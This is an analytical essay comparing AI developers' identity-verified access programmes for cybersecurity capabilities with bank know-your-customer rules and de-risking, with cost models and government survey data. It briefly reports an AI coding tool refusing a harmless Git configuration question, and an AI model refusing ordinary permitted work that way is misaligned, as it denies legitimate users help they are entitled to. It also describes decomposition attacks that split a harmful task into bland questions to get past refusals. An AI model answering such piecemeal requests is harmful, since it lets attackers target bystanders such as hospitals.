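# Identity checks for cyber-capable AI models and the precedent of bank de-risking

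## What identity-verified access and de-risking are

Identity-verified access, usually called a trusted access programme, means that an AI developer withholds some of a model's abilities until a user proves who they are and explains what they want to do. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted it for cybersecurity in the first half of 2026. Applicants send a passport and a description of their work, and if the company approves, the model stops refusing many requests about finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

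Banks have vetted customers in much the same way for decades. Because some lawful customers cost more to check than they bring in, many banks have closed or refused their accounts rather than check them, a practice called de-risking. Whether AI companies are starting to do the same is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how de-risking is defined.

### Why a company cannot judge by the request

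A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders look for vulnerabilities in order to repair them, and often write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious and should be repaired first. Attackers also look for vulnerabilities and write exploits, but they don't repair the flaws.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a case that suggests how little separates defensive from criminal use of a model. OpenAI had GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model it had trained for security work, examine V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model found that V8's compiler skipped a safety check when converting values into whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number to look up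 an item in a list, the compiler could wrongly assume the item was inside the list and leave out the usual test, which would let an attacker read or overwrite memory outside the list. The model also found a second flaw that opened a way out of the sandbox meant to contain such damage. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. The model's part would have looked the same if someone had sold the findings to a criminal group.

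Such requests are dual-use, meaning they serve both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". Knowing whether the code belongs to the user would settle which purpose the request serves, but the word "my" is only the user's claim.

Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that whether an ambiguous request does harm depends on who makes it and why, but a model has only the text to go on. Anyone can falsely claim in the chat to be a hospital's security officer, so a provider that judges by text alone will refuse some honest users and help some dishonest ones. It will also be open to decomposition attacks, in which an attacker breaks an obviously harmful task into a series of bland questions and gets an answer to each. Wybitul proposes sorting the model's outputs into risk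 categories, requiring a credential for each sensitive category, and refusing by default anyone who lacks it.

Wybitul argues that verified access can only help honest users whom the model already refuses, because they can either live with the refusal as before or verify and get an answer. This holds as long as refusal is the starting point. When a provider puts a check on something that anyone could do the week before, people who cannot pass the check lose that ability, and Wybitul grants that even a perfect system then burdens lawful users. Both things have happened. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security practitioner described how Anthropic's coding tool blocked a question about configuration options in Git, the common version-control software, in the same month that Anthropic launched its verification scheme. The practitioner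 was approved a few days after registering.

How much approval matters depends on the work. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced offensive techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved users can reach, completed 95.0% of them, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%. For users with the lower of OpenAI's two grades of approval, the general model still completed only 2.0%. Because these requests were for advanced techniques, the gap overstates what an ordinary defender loses. But ordinary defenders were also getting refusals across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

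Asking AI users for credentials is a recent idea. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unsolved technical questions, suggested that users might authenticate, for instance as certified security experts, before getting access to dual-use capabilities. It described all such proposals as hypothetical. OpenAI opened its pilot less than two years later.

### Know your customer, in three steps

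Know your customer, or KYC, is the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is, what they will use a service for, and whether their later conduct fits. American banks have this duty under the Bank Secrecy Act and its rules, which, according to the Washington State Legislature's summary, require financial institutions to verify customers' identities, keep transaction records, run anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious activity. Payments are hard to judge for the same reason as security requests. The payment order for a transfer to Somalia looks the same whether the money will buy food or pay an armed group.

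OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) borrows the banks' term KYC ("know your customer"). It lists "strong KYC and identity verification" among the clear, objective criteria by which the company hoped to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. The practitioner whom Anthropic's tool had blocked drew the parallel with banking in three steps, which are the ones banks use.

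A bank does not open a current account until the applicant has produced identification, such as a passport that matches the name on the form. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks an individual for a physical government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie taken with a phone. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out photocopies, mobile driving licences and student cards. Persona, an outside verification vendor, collects and holds the documents. OpenAI uses Persona too, and since September 2026 it has also required individual members to log in with a physical security key, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains. An ID check ties a person to an account on the day of the check, and the key makes it harder for somebody else to take over the account afterwards.

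The next step is customer due diligence, which means learning the customer's purpose and watching whether their conduct matches it. Suppose a corner shop tells its bank to expect a few thousand dollars of takings a week and then begins wiring large sums abroad. The bank can compare the transfers with what the shop told it, ask questions and, if the answers are poor, file a report. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their security work and how they will use its model Claude, and by default it requires them to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. A company that was approved to test its own systems and then started probing a client's would be breaking the terms. These requirements are a closer match to due diligence than the automatic filters that block suspicious commands, which the practitioner's post uses for the comparison. A filter that stops an unknown user has no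 information about that user's normal activity, which a bank's monitoring depends on.

Banks add enhanced due diligence, a deeper and more expensive review, for customers in a higher-risk class. A typical example is a money transmitter, a business that sends money for customers, often migrants' remittances, and needs a bank account to do so. The bank may ask for its licence, its anti-money-laundering procedures and a list of the countries it pays into, and then keep sampling its transfers. The comparable customer for an AI company is a penetration-testing firm, which clients pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses it finds. To get the looser of Anthropic's standard grades of access, such a firm must show something like an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability, and must attest to controls that include background checks.

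Deeper reviews rely more on judgement. In April, OpenAI aimed to use objective criteria, but the factors it now lists for its programme, Daybreak, include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which no document proves.

### What counts as de-risking

In 2012, during a famine that killed more than 250,000 people, Somalis warned that American banks were closing the accounts of the Somali-American firms that sent remittances to Somalia. The banks said they could not manage the risk of sending money to a country with designated terrorist groups and a weakly governed financial sector. The US Treasury replied that it could not force a bank to keep a customer and that no agency had asked for the closures. Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-risking* describes these events and reports that the firms now rely mainly on cash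 couriers.

Congress defined de-risking in section 6215 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, part of that year's defence bill (U.S. Congress, *NDAA AMLA*, 2021). A financial institution de-risks when it drops, turns away or limits its dealings with one customer, or a whole class of them, instead of managing the risk as risk-based rules expect. The motives the definition gives as examples are profitability, reputation, a lower appetite for risk, burdensome or unclear regulation, and sanctions. The Charity & Security Network, a nonprofit group that lobbied for the provision, emphasised the contrast between avoiding risk and managing it.

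Treasury's De-risking Strategy of April 2023, which the same Act required, defines de-risking more narrowly. Davis Polk, an American law firm, quotes its concern with "wholesale, indiscriminate decisions about broad categories of customers" and notes that "considered, risk-based decisions" fall outside it. Just Security objected that Treasury had conflated two ideas. Treasury's wording excludes both cases where a bank fairly drops a customer after a careful assessment and cases where it drops a single customer after a superficial one.

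Neither definition legally applies to AI companies, since both concern financial institutions. Applied to them by analogy, the definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same event. For example, a freelance security researcher might apply to an AI company for looser restrictions, and an employee might refuse after reading the application and looking up the researcher's published work.

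Under the Act's definition, refusing one customer can be de-risking, depending on the reason. If the reviewer found that the published work belonged to somebody else, the refusal was a way of managing risk, not de-risking. If the reviewer thought the researcher was probably honest but saw no point in monitoring one small account, the refusal was de-risking. Under Treasury's definition, neither refusal is de-risking, because the company considered one person individually. Even if the company refused a thousand such freelancers one at a time, Treasury's definition might not cover the refusals unless somebody could show that the individual reviews were a formality and the company had really decided against freelancers as a group.

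The Act's wider sense of de-risking suits AI access better, because these programmes decide by application and a pattern of exclusion would build up case by case. Applying it takes more evidence, though, because it requires knowing why the company refused, and refused applicants seldom learn that.

Debanking, a word more common in politics, is an even looser term that means losing or being refused a bank account for any reason. If a bank closes a customer's account after discovering fraud, the customer has been debanked, but the closure is not de-risking.

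### Three ways to be shut out

The rules themselves exclude some people. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their more permissive grades of access for organisations, so a freelancer who applies to Anthropic can get only the lowest grade, and OpenAI's Daybreak Red has no application route for individuals. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed other factors that might disqualify an organisation, including the legal environment in which it operates and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Such a rule can exclude someone without anyone making a mistake, but the rule may still be a bad one. Wybitul warned that credentials which exist only in some countries would exclude legitimate researchers elsewhere.

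Others are rejected in error. When a check turns away a genuine, lawful applicant, the error is called a false rejection. An applicant in the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* passed Persona's identity check, but OpenAI turned them down and its support staff could not find out why. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. In another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user reported losing a month-old approval because of a fault that OpenAI acknowledged, then failing the repeat check needed to regain it.

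The second story is stronger evidence of error because the company admitted the fault that started it. The first is harder to interpret because Persona confirms identity, while OpenAI decides separately about trust and access. An applicant can therefore pass Persona's check and still be refused by OpenAI without any malfunction. The rejection message gave two possible reasons, that OpenAI could not verify the applicant's identity or that the account was ineligible, so an applicant could not tell whether the rejection followed a rule or was a mistake.

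The remaining group never applies. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about what would happen to their documents, despite Anthropic's assurances. Security researchers have a further concern, since verification ties their legal name to a log of requests about hacking. Wybitul lists surveillance and leaks among the risks of such systems. A consultant who has promised clients confidentiality may balk at data retention alone. A company's approval figures don't include people who were deterred from applying, so a programme could report that it accepts nearly every applicant and still be missing much of the profession.

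### Four questions

Refusals alone do not show whether lawful users are being excluded, because a working check also refuses people. That requires evidence about people with honest purposes, including those who were barred by a rule or never applied.

A company may turn a freelancer away because freelancers are riskier, because reviewing one takes as long as reviewing a firm and earns far less, or because the company fears being blamed for a breach. The practitioner who compared Anthropic's scheme with KYC could not tell whether Anthropic was acting out of concern for safety or to protect itself in court. Treasury named profitability as the main reason banks de-risk, though which factors determine profitability is disputed.

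AI providers do not always exclude the same people. OpenAI refused the forum applicant but Anthropic accepted them, so they lost only one tool. In contrast, nearly every bank refused the Somali-American firms. Just Security argued that this kind of shared refusal is a more serious problem than de-risking in Treasury's sense, since it can arise even when each bank has weighed the risk carefully.

People who are denied a service may turn to an alternative that is harder to monitor. Cash couriers kept money moving to Somalia, but they are harder to trace, and Congress gave that danger as one of its reasons for acting on de-risking. In AI the obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download without an identity check and run outside its maker's control, with nobody monitoring its use. When OpenAI opened its programme in February 2026, it expected that many cyber-capable models,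 including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

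## The economics of turning away lawful customers

A company may turn away an honest freelancer it doesn't consider dangerous because it expects to spend more on checking and keeping the account than the account would earn. A short calculation shows how concerns about risk become concerns about profit.

### Keep or drop

Let *m* be the margin a provider expects to earn from a customer in a year, after the ordinary costs of service. Let *c* be the yearly cost of checking that customer, *p* the chance that the customer seriously misuses the service and the provider suffers for it, and *L* the penalty, liability and reputational damage that would follow. A provider that looks only at its own money keeps the customer when

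*m* > *c* + *p* × *L*

The product *p* × *L* is the expected loss, or the average cost per customer over many similar customers. If one customer in 20,000 causes a loss of $10 million, the average cost to the provider is $500 per customer, although 19,999 of the 20,000 cost it nothing.

McGough (2016), in *Evaluating the Impact of AML/CFT Regulations*, a student paper from Duke University, models a bank deciding whether to serve a money transmitter. With profit π, compliance cost C, fine F and probability of enforcement p, the bank's expected value simplifies to π − C − pF, and the bank refuses when this is negative. McGough treats p as the chance that the bank makes a mistake combined with the chance that a regulator notices, so p can rise when a regulator looks harder at remittances, even if customers are no more criminal than before. McGough had no data to estimate these terms, so the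 model explains why a bank might de-risk but can't show that any bank did so for that reason.

People disagree about what belongs in *L*. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* lists both liability and reputational damage among the considerations that led banks to pull back from correspondent banking, which means making payments for foreign banks. *Debanked* (Whyte, 2024), a paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, argues that reputation hardly matters. It cites HSBC, whose shares rose by 30% in 2012, the year its laundering of money for Mexican drug cartels became public. The bank's loss came from a $1.9 billion American fine. One bank's share price over one year is weak evidence, since shares rise for many reasons. Reputational damage might also hurt an AI company more than a bank, if the company's business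 customers can switch to another model in an afternoon.

The calculation leaves out the refused person's losses. If a researcher loses $3,000 of work because a provider refuses them, the provider loses only *m*. The calculation does include the losses of misuse victims, as long as somebody can make the provider pay for them.

There are good reasons to make the provider pay for harm done by attackers it admits. Spier and Van Loo (2025) point out that people who do harm through online platforms are often anonymous, abroad or too poor to cover the damage. Many victims are also bystanders who never used the platform, so they cannot protect themselves by leaving it. A hospital that a criminal attacked with a model's help would be one such bystander. If *L* were zero, a provider would have little financial reason to spend on checks, and it would admit attackers along with everyone else.

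Liability rules, however, usually punish a provider for a false acceptance, when a check passes an impostor or a malicious applicant, and seldom for a false rejection. Copyright law gives an idea of the result. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform escapes liability if it didn't know of infringing material and removes it quickly once notified. YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, most of which led to removal. Spier and Van Loo think the law did make platforms crack down on infringement, but note that many commentators believe platforms take down lawful material to keep their protection. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes the same weakness in rules that make law firms, accountants and investment banks answer for their clients' wrongs. These gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent the wrongdoing.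 They also depend on their clients for income, which gives them a reason to be lenient with large clients.

### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of any company's costs. The lone researcher has a 1 in 20,000 chance of serious misuse in a year, and the security firm has a 1 in 5,000 chance. *L* is $10 million except in the last row.

| Customer | *m* | *c* | *p* × *L* | *c* + *p* × *L* | Provider's choice |
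|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone researcher | $400 | $150 | $500 | $650 | Drop |
| Security firm | $200,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 | Keep |
| Researcher, check at half the cost | $400 | $75 | $500 | $575 | Drop |
| Researcher, *p* cut to 1 in 100,000 | $400 | $150 | $100 | $250 | Keep |
| Researcher, *L* capped at $2 million | $400 | $150 | $100 | $250 | Keep |

The provider drops the researcher and keeps the firm, though the firm is four times as likely to misuse its access. With these margins, the provider would keep serving the firm until the firm's chance of misuse reached about 1 in 51, but would drop the researcher at 1 in 40,000.

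A cheaper check would not persuade the provider to keep the researcher's account, because even a free one would leave an expected loss of $500 against a margin of $400. A more expensive check might, if it also caught more impostors. If a check cost $250 and cut *p* to 1 in 100,000, the total would be $350 and the provider would keep the account. The physical security keys that OpenAI now requires reduce *p* in this way.

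All this assumes that the provider knows *p*, which it can't for a new kind of customer. Suppose it approves 5,000 lone researchers and none of them misuses the model for a year. That would happen about 78% of the time if the true chance of misuse were 1 in 20,000, and about 95% of the time if it were 1 in 100,000. A year without misuse therefore does little to show which rate is correct, yet the provider should drop the researchers at the higher rate and keep them at the lower one. The provider has to guess *p*, and a cautious executive will overestimate it.

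### Why a whole category goes at once

Finding out which customers are safe costs money too. Whyte gives the example of an invented bank customer, Susan Smith, who pays £100 a year in fees and whose balance earns the bank another £20. Serving her costs £20. If she is an average risk, insuring against the trouble she might cause costs £150, so the bank loses £50 a year on her. If she is a low risk, insurance costs only £50 and the bank makes £50. But establishing that she is a low risk costs £100 a year, more than the bank would gain from knowing it, so the bank closes her account without checking. If the check were needed only once, it would pay for itself in two years, so whether checking is worthwhile depends heavily on how often a provider has to repeat it.

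Suppose that, of 100 researchers like the one in the table, 80 have a 1 in 100,000 chance of misuse and the other 20 have a 21 in 100,000 chance. The average is still 1 in 20,000. If the provider could tell the two groups apart, it would admit only the 80, who would bring in $32,000 and carry an expected loss of $8,000. The ordinary check on all 100 applicants costs $15,000, which leaves $9,000, or $90 per applicant, for the deeper review needed to separate the groups. If that review costs $200 per applicant, the provider does better to refuse all 100, including the 80 it would have admitted if it could identify them.

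Whyte uses this logic to explain why banks shun sex workers, racecourse bookmakers, charities and expatriates. Most of these customers are innocent, but a large cash deposit from a bookmaker looks the same as one from a drug dealer. Whyte reports that Barclays closed the accounts of all its expatriate customers in October 2023. The bank did not publish its reason, so the link to checking costs is Whyte's inference. Whyte wants Britain's money-laundering rules scaled back, but the argument about costs does not depend on that view.

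### What heavy penalties do to reporting

In the keep-or-drop calculation, a larger *L* always means fewer customers. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), described in the paper as the first formal analysis of money-laundering enforcement, gives a reason to doubt that the public gets better policing in return.

In Takáts's model, a bank handles one transfer, which may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it a signal that is usually right. It then decides whether to file a report with the government. The government sees the report but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate based on whether the bank filed one. If investigators later prove laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

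This goes wrong when fines are so large that a bank reports every transfer. As an illustration, suppose 1 transfer in 100 is laundering and the bank's signal is right nine times in ten. A transfer that looks clean then has about a 1 in 900 chance of being laundering. If investigators catch 1 in 100 unreported cases, a bank that doesn't report a clean-looking transfer has about a 1 in 89,000 chance of being fined for it. If a report costs $100 to file, not reporting is cheaper as long as the fine is below about $8.9 million. Above that, the bank reports everything. In general, the threshold is the cost of filing divided by the product of two probabilities: that a clean-looking transfer is laundering, and that investigators catch it without a report.

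Fines also have a floor. If monitoring costs $10 a transfer, a fine below about $231,000 is too small to make the bank monitor. Between the floor and the ceiling, the bank monitors every transfer and reports only the suspicious ones, which helps investigators choose their targets. Above the ceiling, the bank reports every transfer, which gives investigators no more information than no reports would. Prosecutions fall to the level they would have had without reporting, and society is worse off than with no fines because it still pays for the monitoring and filing. Takáts concludes that fines on banks should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates harder and is more likely to discover unreported cases.

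American figures fitted the theory when Takáts wrote. Reports from deposit-taking institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These national trends cannot separate the effect of fines from other changes after the attacks of September 2001. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports multiplied and their quality fell in most countries, but that the Netherlands avoided the problem. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared inspected Italian banks with others before and after the inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. The Italian study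 is better designed, but it doesn't refute Takáts, whose model also implies that tougher enforcement improves reporting until the penalty passes the ceiling. Italian penalties may have been below that ceiling.

The bank in Takáts's model can monitor and report, but it cannot drop a customer. If it could, it would compare its fee with the cost of reporting everything, which is $110 a transfer in the example. A bank that earned $15 on a migrant's remittance would stop handling remittances. The same fine could therefore lead banks to send investigators many useless reports about profitable customers and to drop unprofitable ones. An AI company can likewise flag every odd-looking session to its security staff or refuse the user.

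### How refusals spread

One provider's refusal does limited harm if others will take the customer. *Pockets of Poverty*, a study of redlining (the American practice of denying mortgages to whole neighbourhoods), points out that the total supply of credit need not fall when some lenders withdraw, because others may see unmet demand and step in. They might not, however, for several reasons.

Providers may rely on the same information and so refuse the same people. In the 1930s a federal agency drew maps that graded neighbourhoods by lending risk. *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination* compared mapped areas with areas that would probably have received the same grade had their city been mapped. By 1940, property values were substantially lower in the lowest-graded mapped areas than in the comparable unmapped ones, and the gap lasted until the early 1980s. The study concludes that a single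 official source of information can coordinate exclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the verification vendor Persona, so a person whose face its software fails to match could fail verification at both companies. This is less serious than a shared blacklist, because each company still decides for itself whom to trust. A list of refused applicants that circulated among providers would be similar to the maps.

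Providers may also be wary of customers whom other providers have refused. Suppose a researcher's real chance of misuse is 1 in 100,000, and a second provider would accept them because the total cost of $250 is below its $400 margin. If that provider learns that a rival refused the researcher, it may suspect the rival knew something and raise its estimate to 1 in 30,000. The total cost then rises to about $483, and the second provider refuses too.

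The strength of this effect in practice is uncertain. Darmouni (2020), in *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch*, tested it on American companies that lost their lenders in the financial crisis. A lender that must cut back drops its worst borrowers first, so any company looking for a new lender looks suspect. Companies whose old bank was badly hurt should carry less of this stigma, because such a bank drops good borrowers too. These companies did find new lenders more easily, but Darmouni traced nearly all of that advantage to facts every lender could see. Lenders' private knowledge about their borrowers had too small an effect to explain the fall in lending. However, the median loan in the sample was about $300 million, and Darmouni found a larger information gap for smaller and more opaque borrowers. The effect could therefore be stronger for a freelance security researcher, who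 is a very opaque customer, although a second AI provider will often not know about the first refusal.

Exclusion can also reinforce itself within one company. Lang and Nakamura (1988), in *Information losses in a dynamic model of credit*, describe a loan market in which safer borrowers leave when lenders charge more for risk. With fewer loans to learn from, lenders become less certain about future borrowers, which tends to raise the charge for risk again. McGough applies the idea to bank accounts, using the example of an international bank that grew worried about its correspondent in Estonia. The suspicious payments were coming from a Danish bank one step further back, but the international bank cut the relationship at once and could no longer see the payments while it investigated. An AI company that refuses all freelancers will likewise never learn how freelancers behave, so it will have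 no evidence to correct its first guess about *p*. If the checks are tiresome, honest people with other options may be the first to give up, leaving a riskier applicant pool.

Liability for a customer's customers can lead a company to refuse that customer, which also affects the people the customer serves. McGough found that American rules and official statements conflict over whether a bank must know the people its money-transmitting clients serve, and argues that a bank in doubt will protect itself by dropping the client. A business that builds a security product on another company's AI model and sells it to users the model's maker does not know could face the same problem.

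### When exclusion should not happen

Competition protects customers if at least one provider expects different earnings or losses from serving them. Five providers that each earn $400 from a researcher and fear a $10 million loss will all make the same decision, and price competition makes refusal more likely by shrinking *m*. Small providers may not be more willing to accept these customers, since compliance can be a heavier burden for them. According to *Weight of Compliance* (2026), the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules averaged 0.83% of assets at small American banks and 0.08% at large ones, based on 2018 figures. Competition helps more when providers compete for customers' future business. A provider that expects a freelancer to join a security firm later and bring the firm along as a customer might put *m* at $700 instead of $400, which is enough to cover the $650.

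Cheaper checks help customers whose margin falls just short. At a margin of $600, halving the cost of the check would save the researcher's account. The researcher could also pay a surcharge of a little over $250, which would make the account profitable. But a criminal who expects to make a great deal from an attack would gladly pay it too, so a surcharge works only alongside a check that still catches such people.

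If a provider also offers a good general model that anybody can use without a check, a refusal does less harm to a researcher, who can do most of the work with that model. But the provider also loses less by refusing. Suppose the researcher would spend $300 of the $400 on the general model anyway. Approval then adds only $100 of margin, which doesn't cover a $150 check even if the researcher poses no risk. A better general model should therefore lead to more refusals, with less harm to the researcher from each. For advanced offensive techniques, though, OpenAI's tests suggest that the general model is no substitute.

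### Telling cost from danger

A provider excludes an applicant because of danger when the chance of misuse is too high for any ordinary profit margin to cover. It excludes an applicant because of cost when it would accept a bigger spender with the same chance of misuse. Providers cite risk in both cases, but the two kinds of exclusion should produce different evidence.

The difference would be clearest among applicants with equal credentials and similar work who spend different amounts. If cost is driving the decisions, the company accepts the larger spenders and refuses the smaller ones. An offer to pay for a deeper review tests the same thing. A company that refused an applicant because of cost should take the money and look again. A company that puts the applicant's chance of misuse at 1 in 100 faces an expected loss of $100,000 on the figures above, so no plausible fee will change its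 decision.

The timing of refusals also helps show whether a company is turning customers away because of cost or danger. Suppose a lawsuit or a government threat doubles *L* to $20 million, but nobody has learned anything new about users. The total for a researcher with a 1 in 50,000 chance of misuse rises from $350 to $550, and the researcher loses access. The security firm's total rises from $7,000 to $9,000, and it keeps its access. Refusals that jump after legal pressure and fall mainly on small accounts point to cost, while refusals that follow a discovered abuse and fall on accounts of every size that resemble the abuser's point to danger. The pattern is harder to read when a company releases a stronger model, because that increases both the harm a misuser could do and the blame the company could face.

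Companies could test whether they hold small customers to a higher bar by looking at misuse among the customers they accept. If the bar is much higher for small customers, those who get through should misuse the service less often than large customers do. Averages can mislead, because a few very safe firms could lower the average for a group that also includes risky ones, so the fair comparison is between the riskiest small customers and the riskiest large customers the company accepted. Outsiders cannot make this comparison without the company's data.

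Rules that reserve access for organisations could be explained by either the cost of checking customers or the danger they pose. One review of a firm may cover fifty employees, which lowers the cost of checking each one, and a firm can supervise and dismiss its staff, which may make each of them less dangerous. Sole traders who set up one-person companies offer a way to tell the two explanations apart. Incorporation does not add a colleague to supervise the work, so if it is enough to turn a refusal into an approval, the rule is a poor measure of danger.

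## Surveys and official inquiries into lost bank accounts

Banks seldom publish data that would show whether they turn customers away because of cost or because of risk. Most of what outsiders know about de-risking comes from asking banks about their reasons and customers about their experiences.

### Banks near the Mexican border

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 406 banks after people and businesses near the Mexican border reported losing accounts. The sample included all 115 banks that operated in the border region. The survey was sent between July and September 2017 and asked what the banks had done from 2014 to 2016. The weighted response rate was 46.5%. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) estimates that 80% of the border banks, plus or minus 11 points, limited or refused accounts for customers considered a high money-laundering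 risk because those customers drew closer regulatory oversight.

GAO addressed its question about reasons to banks that had already restricted at least one kind of business. The published shares (80% yes, 17.5% no, 2.5% unsure) match the answers of only 40 banks, 32 of which said yes. By the same arithmetic, about 52 border banks answered the survey. A little over 60% of them, still a majority, both restricted a kind of customer and gave oversight as a reason.

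Among banks with no branches in the border region, an estimated 74% of those that restricted customers gave the same reason, which is within the margin of error of the border figure.

GAO also asked banks why they had closed existing accounts. Each bank could give several reasons, and the border banks answered the two questions differently.

| Reason given by border banks | For limiting or refusing a kind of customer | For closing accounts |
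|---|---|---|
| Outside the bank's risk tolerance | 88.1% | Not asked |
| Drew heightened oversight | 80.0% | 63.2% |
| Bank could not manage the risk | 69.0% | 47.5% |
| Bank's reputation | 65.0% | 67.6% |
| Compliance cost made the customer type unprofitable | 64.3% | 39.5% |
| Bank had filed suspicious activity reports | Not asked | 92.5% |
| Customer did not supply information | Not asked | 80.0% |

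Banks mostly closed accounts over something a particular customer had done or failed to do. Cost mattered more when they decided which kinds of customer to accept, and sampling error does not easily explain the gap between 64.3% and 39.5%. A survey of closed accounts would therefore miss much of the exclusion that cost produces. The same would be true of AI access programmes, which mostly exclude people when they apply.

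The answers also show the difference between managing a risk and avoiding it. Cash-intensive small businesses, such as restaurants and used-car dealers, can easily disguise criminal takings. Yet 84% of border banks offered them accounts without restriction, and about three-quarters of the banks that reported closures had closed some of these accounts. These banks accepted such customers and dealt with the suspicious ones individually. Money services businesses include money transmitters, cheque cashers and currency dealers. Only 24% of border banks offered them accounts without restriction, and 75% limited or refused them. However, GAO's published figures combine limiting with refusing, so a bank that accepted transmitters after a site visit counts the same as a bank that turned them all away.

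Most banks closed some accounts for laundering-related reasons, but few customers were affected. GAO estimated that banks nationwide closed 37,725 business accounts for these reasons in 2014 and 45,517 in 2015, or about 1 in 850 and 1 in 760. Many of these closures followed real evidence of crime, which GAO does not count as de-risking. One bank's policy can also account for most closures. Fifteen banks told GAO they had closed 5,396 personal accounts in the border region in 2016, and a single very large bank closed 4,402 of them.

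Even a customer whose account is closed after a suspicious activity report may have done nothing wrong. Three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, between one and four. Some banks also told GAO that they had reported activity they did not think was suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners, the officials who inspect banks. If a bank does both, an honest customer can lose an account because of a report that the bank did not believe. Takáts's model predicted the defensive reports but leaves out the harm that automatic closures do to customers.

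GAO also held discussion groups in three border towns. One woman who ran a produce business lost her account because her affiliated company in Mexico deposited more money in it than the bank would tolerate. It took her almost seven months to open another. Local officials and chambers of commerce had recruited the participants, so their experiences show how a closure can hurt a lawful business but not how often this happens.

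### Money transmitters and their agents

For *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), GAO interviewed 12 of the 18 money transmitters that together handled at least about 80% of the market for transfers from the United States to each of four countries: Somalia, Haiti, Liberia and Nepal. All 12 said that they or their agents, usually shops that take in the cash, had lost bank accounts in the previous ten years. The four that served Somalia were the worst affected, and two of them had lost every corporate account. The four large global firms reported that their agents had lost accounts, which is less damaging than losing their own.

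Nine of the 12 firms used couriers or armoured trucks to move cash. Some had no bank account, while for others bank fees had risen so much that a truck was cheaper. One firm serving Haiti said that the monthly cost of moving money from its agents to its main account had risen from about $15,000 to about $90,000. Most firms said they had absorbed such costs and raised their prices slightly or not at all. The migrants GAO interviewed were generally satisfied with the service.

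Treasury officials told GAO that they saw no evidence of falling remittances, which suggests that families were still receiving money but doesn't show how it was sent. The remittance figures that banks report leave out transfers they make for money transmitters, so Treasury could not tell how much had moved from banks to couriers. Treasury also relied on World Bank estimates that don't cover Somalia, where money transmitters had lost the most. Treasury officials acknowledged that the scale of the account closures was largely unknown.

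Of the 193 banks that answered GAO's survey, seven had served a money transmitter that sent funds to any of the four countries, and three of those seven had closed at least one such account. The survey could not show how many of the other 186 had turned such firms away, how many had never received an application, and how many had discouraged firms from applying. GAO also interviewed eight very large banks, which together reported 47% of all remittances by US banks. Seven of the eight had no correspondent relationship with a bank in any of the four countries, and the other had one only in Haiti.

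The World Bank tried to measure the problem internationally in 2015, at the request of the G20 group of large economies. Its *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015) draws on answers from 13 governments, 25 banks and 82 remittance firms. The response rate was 16% for the firms and 0.8% for the banks, of which the World Bank had contacted 3,000. The World Bank concedes in the report that the banks' answers have no statistical significance.

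Among the firms, 28% had no access to a bank account, 45% said their agents had none, and 46% had received notice that a bank was about to close an account. Of the 23 firms without access, 17 settled payments in other ways, including through other remittance firms, shipments of cash and personal bank accounts. The other six could not operate regularly through banks.

The share of firms that had no account closed during the year fell from 67% in 2010 to 42% in 2014, which suggests that the problem was growing. Two biases affect these figures in opposite directions. Some firms joined the survey after a trade association or a public announcement alerted them to it, and firms with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. But the survey took place in 2015, so it missed firms that had lost their accounts in earlier years and gone out of business. Results also varied by country. The four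 firms that answered for India reported no recent closures, and firms in Japan and Turkey reported no problem yet but thought they might face one later.

A companion survey covered correspondent banking. The World Bank (2015) concluded from the two surveys that large global banks were restricting or ending relationships with other financial institutions and that remittance firms were finding it harder to get bank services. According to the World Bank's summary of the results, more than 69% of the banking authorities in the companion survey said remittance firms were among those most affected, compared with 44% for small and medium domestic banks and 26% for small and medium exporters. A remittance firm can therefore lose access when its own bank drops it, and also when a foreign bank drops its bank.

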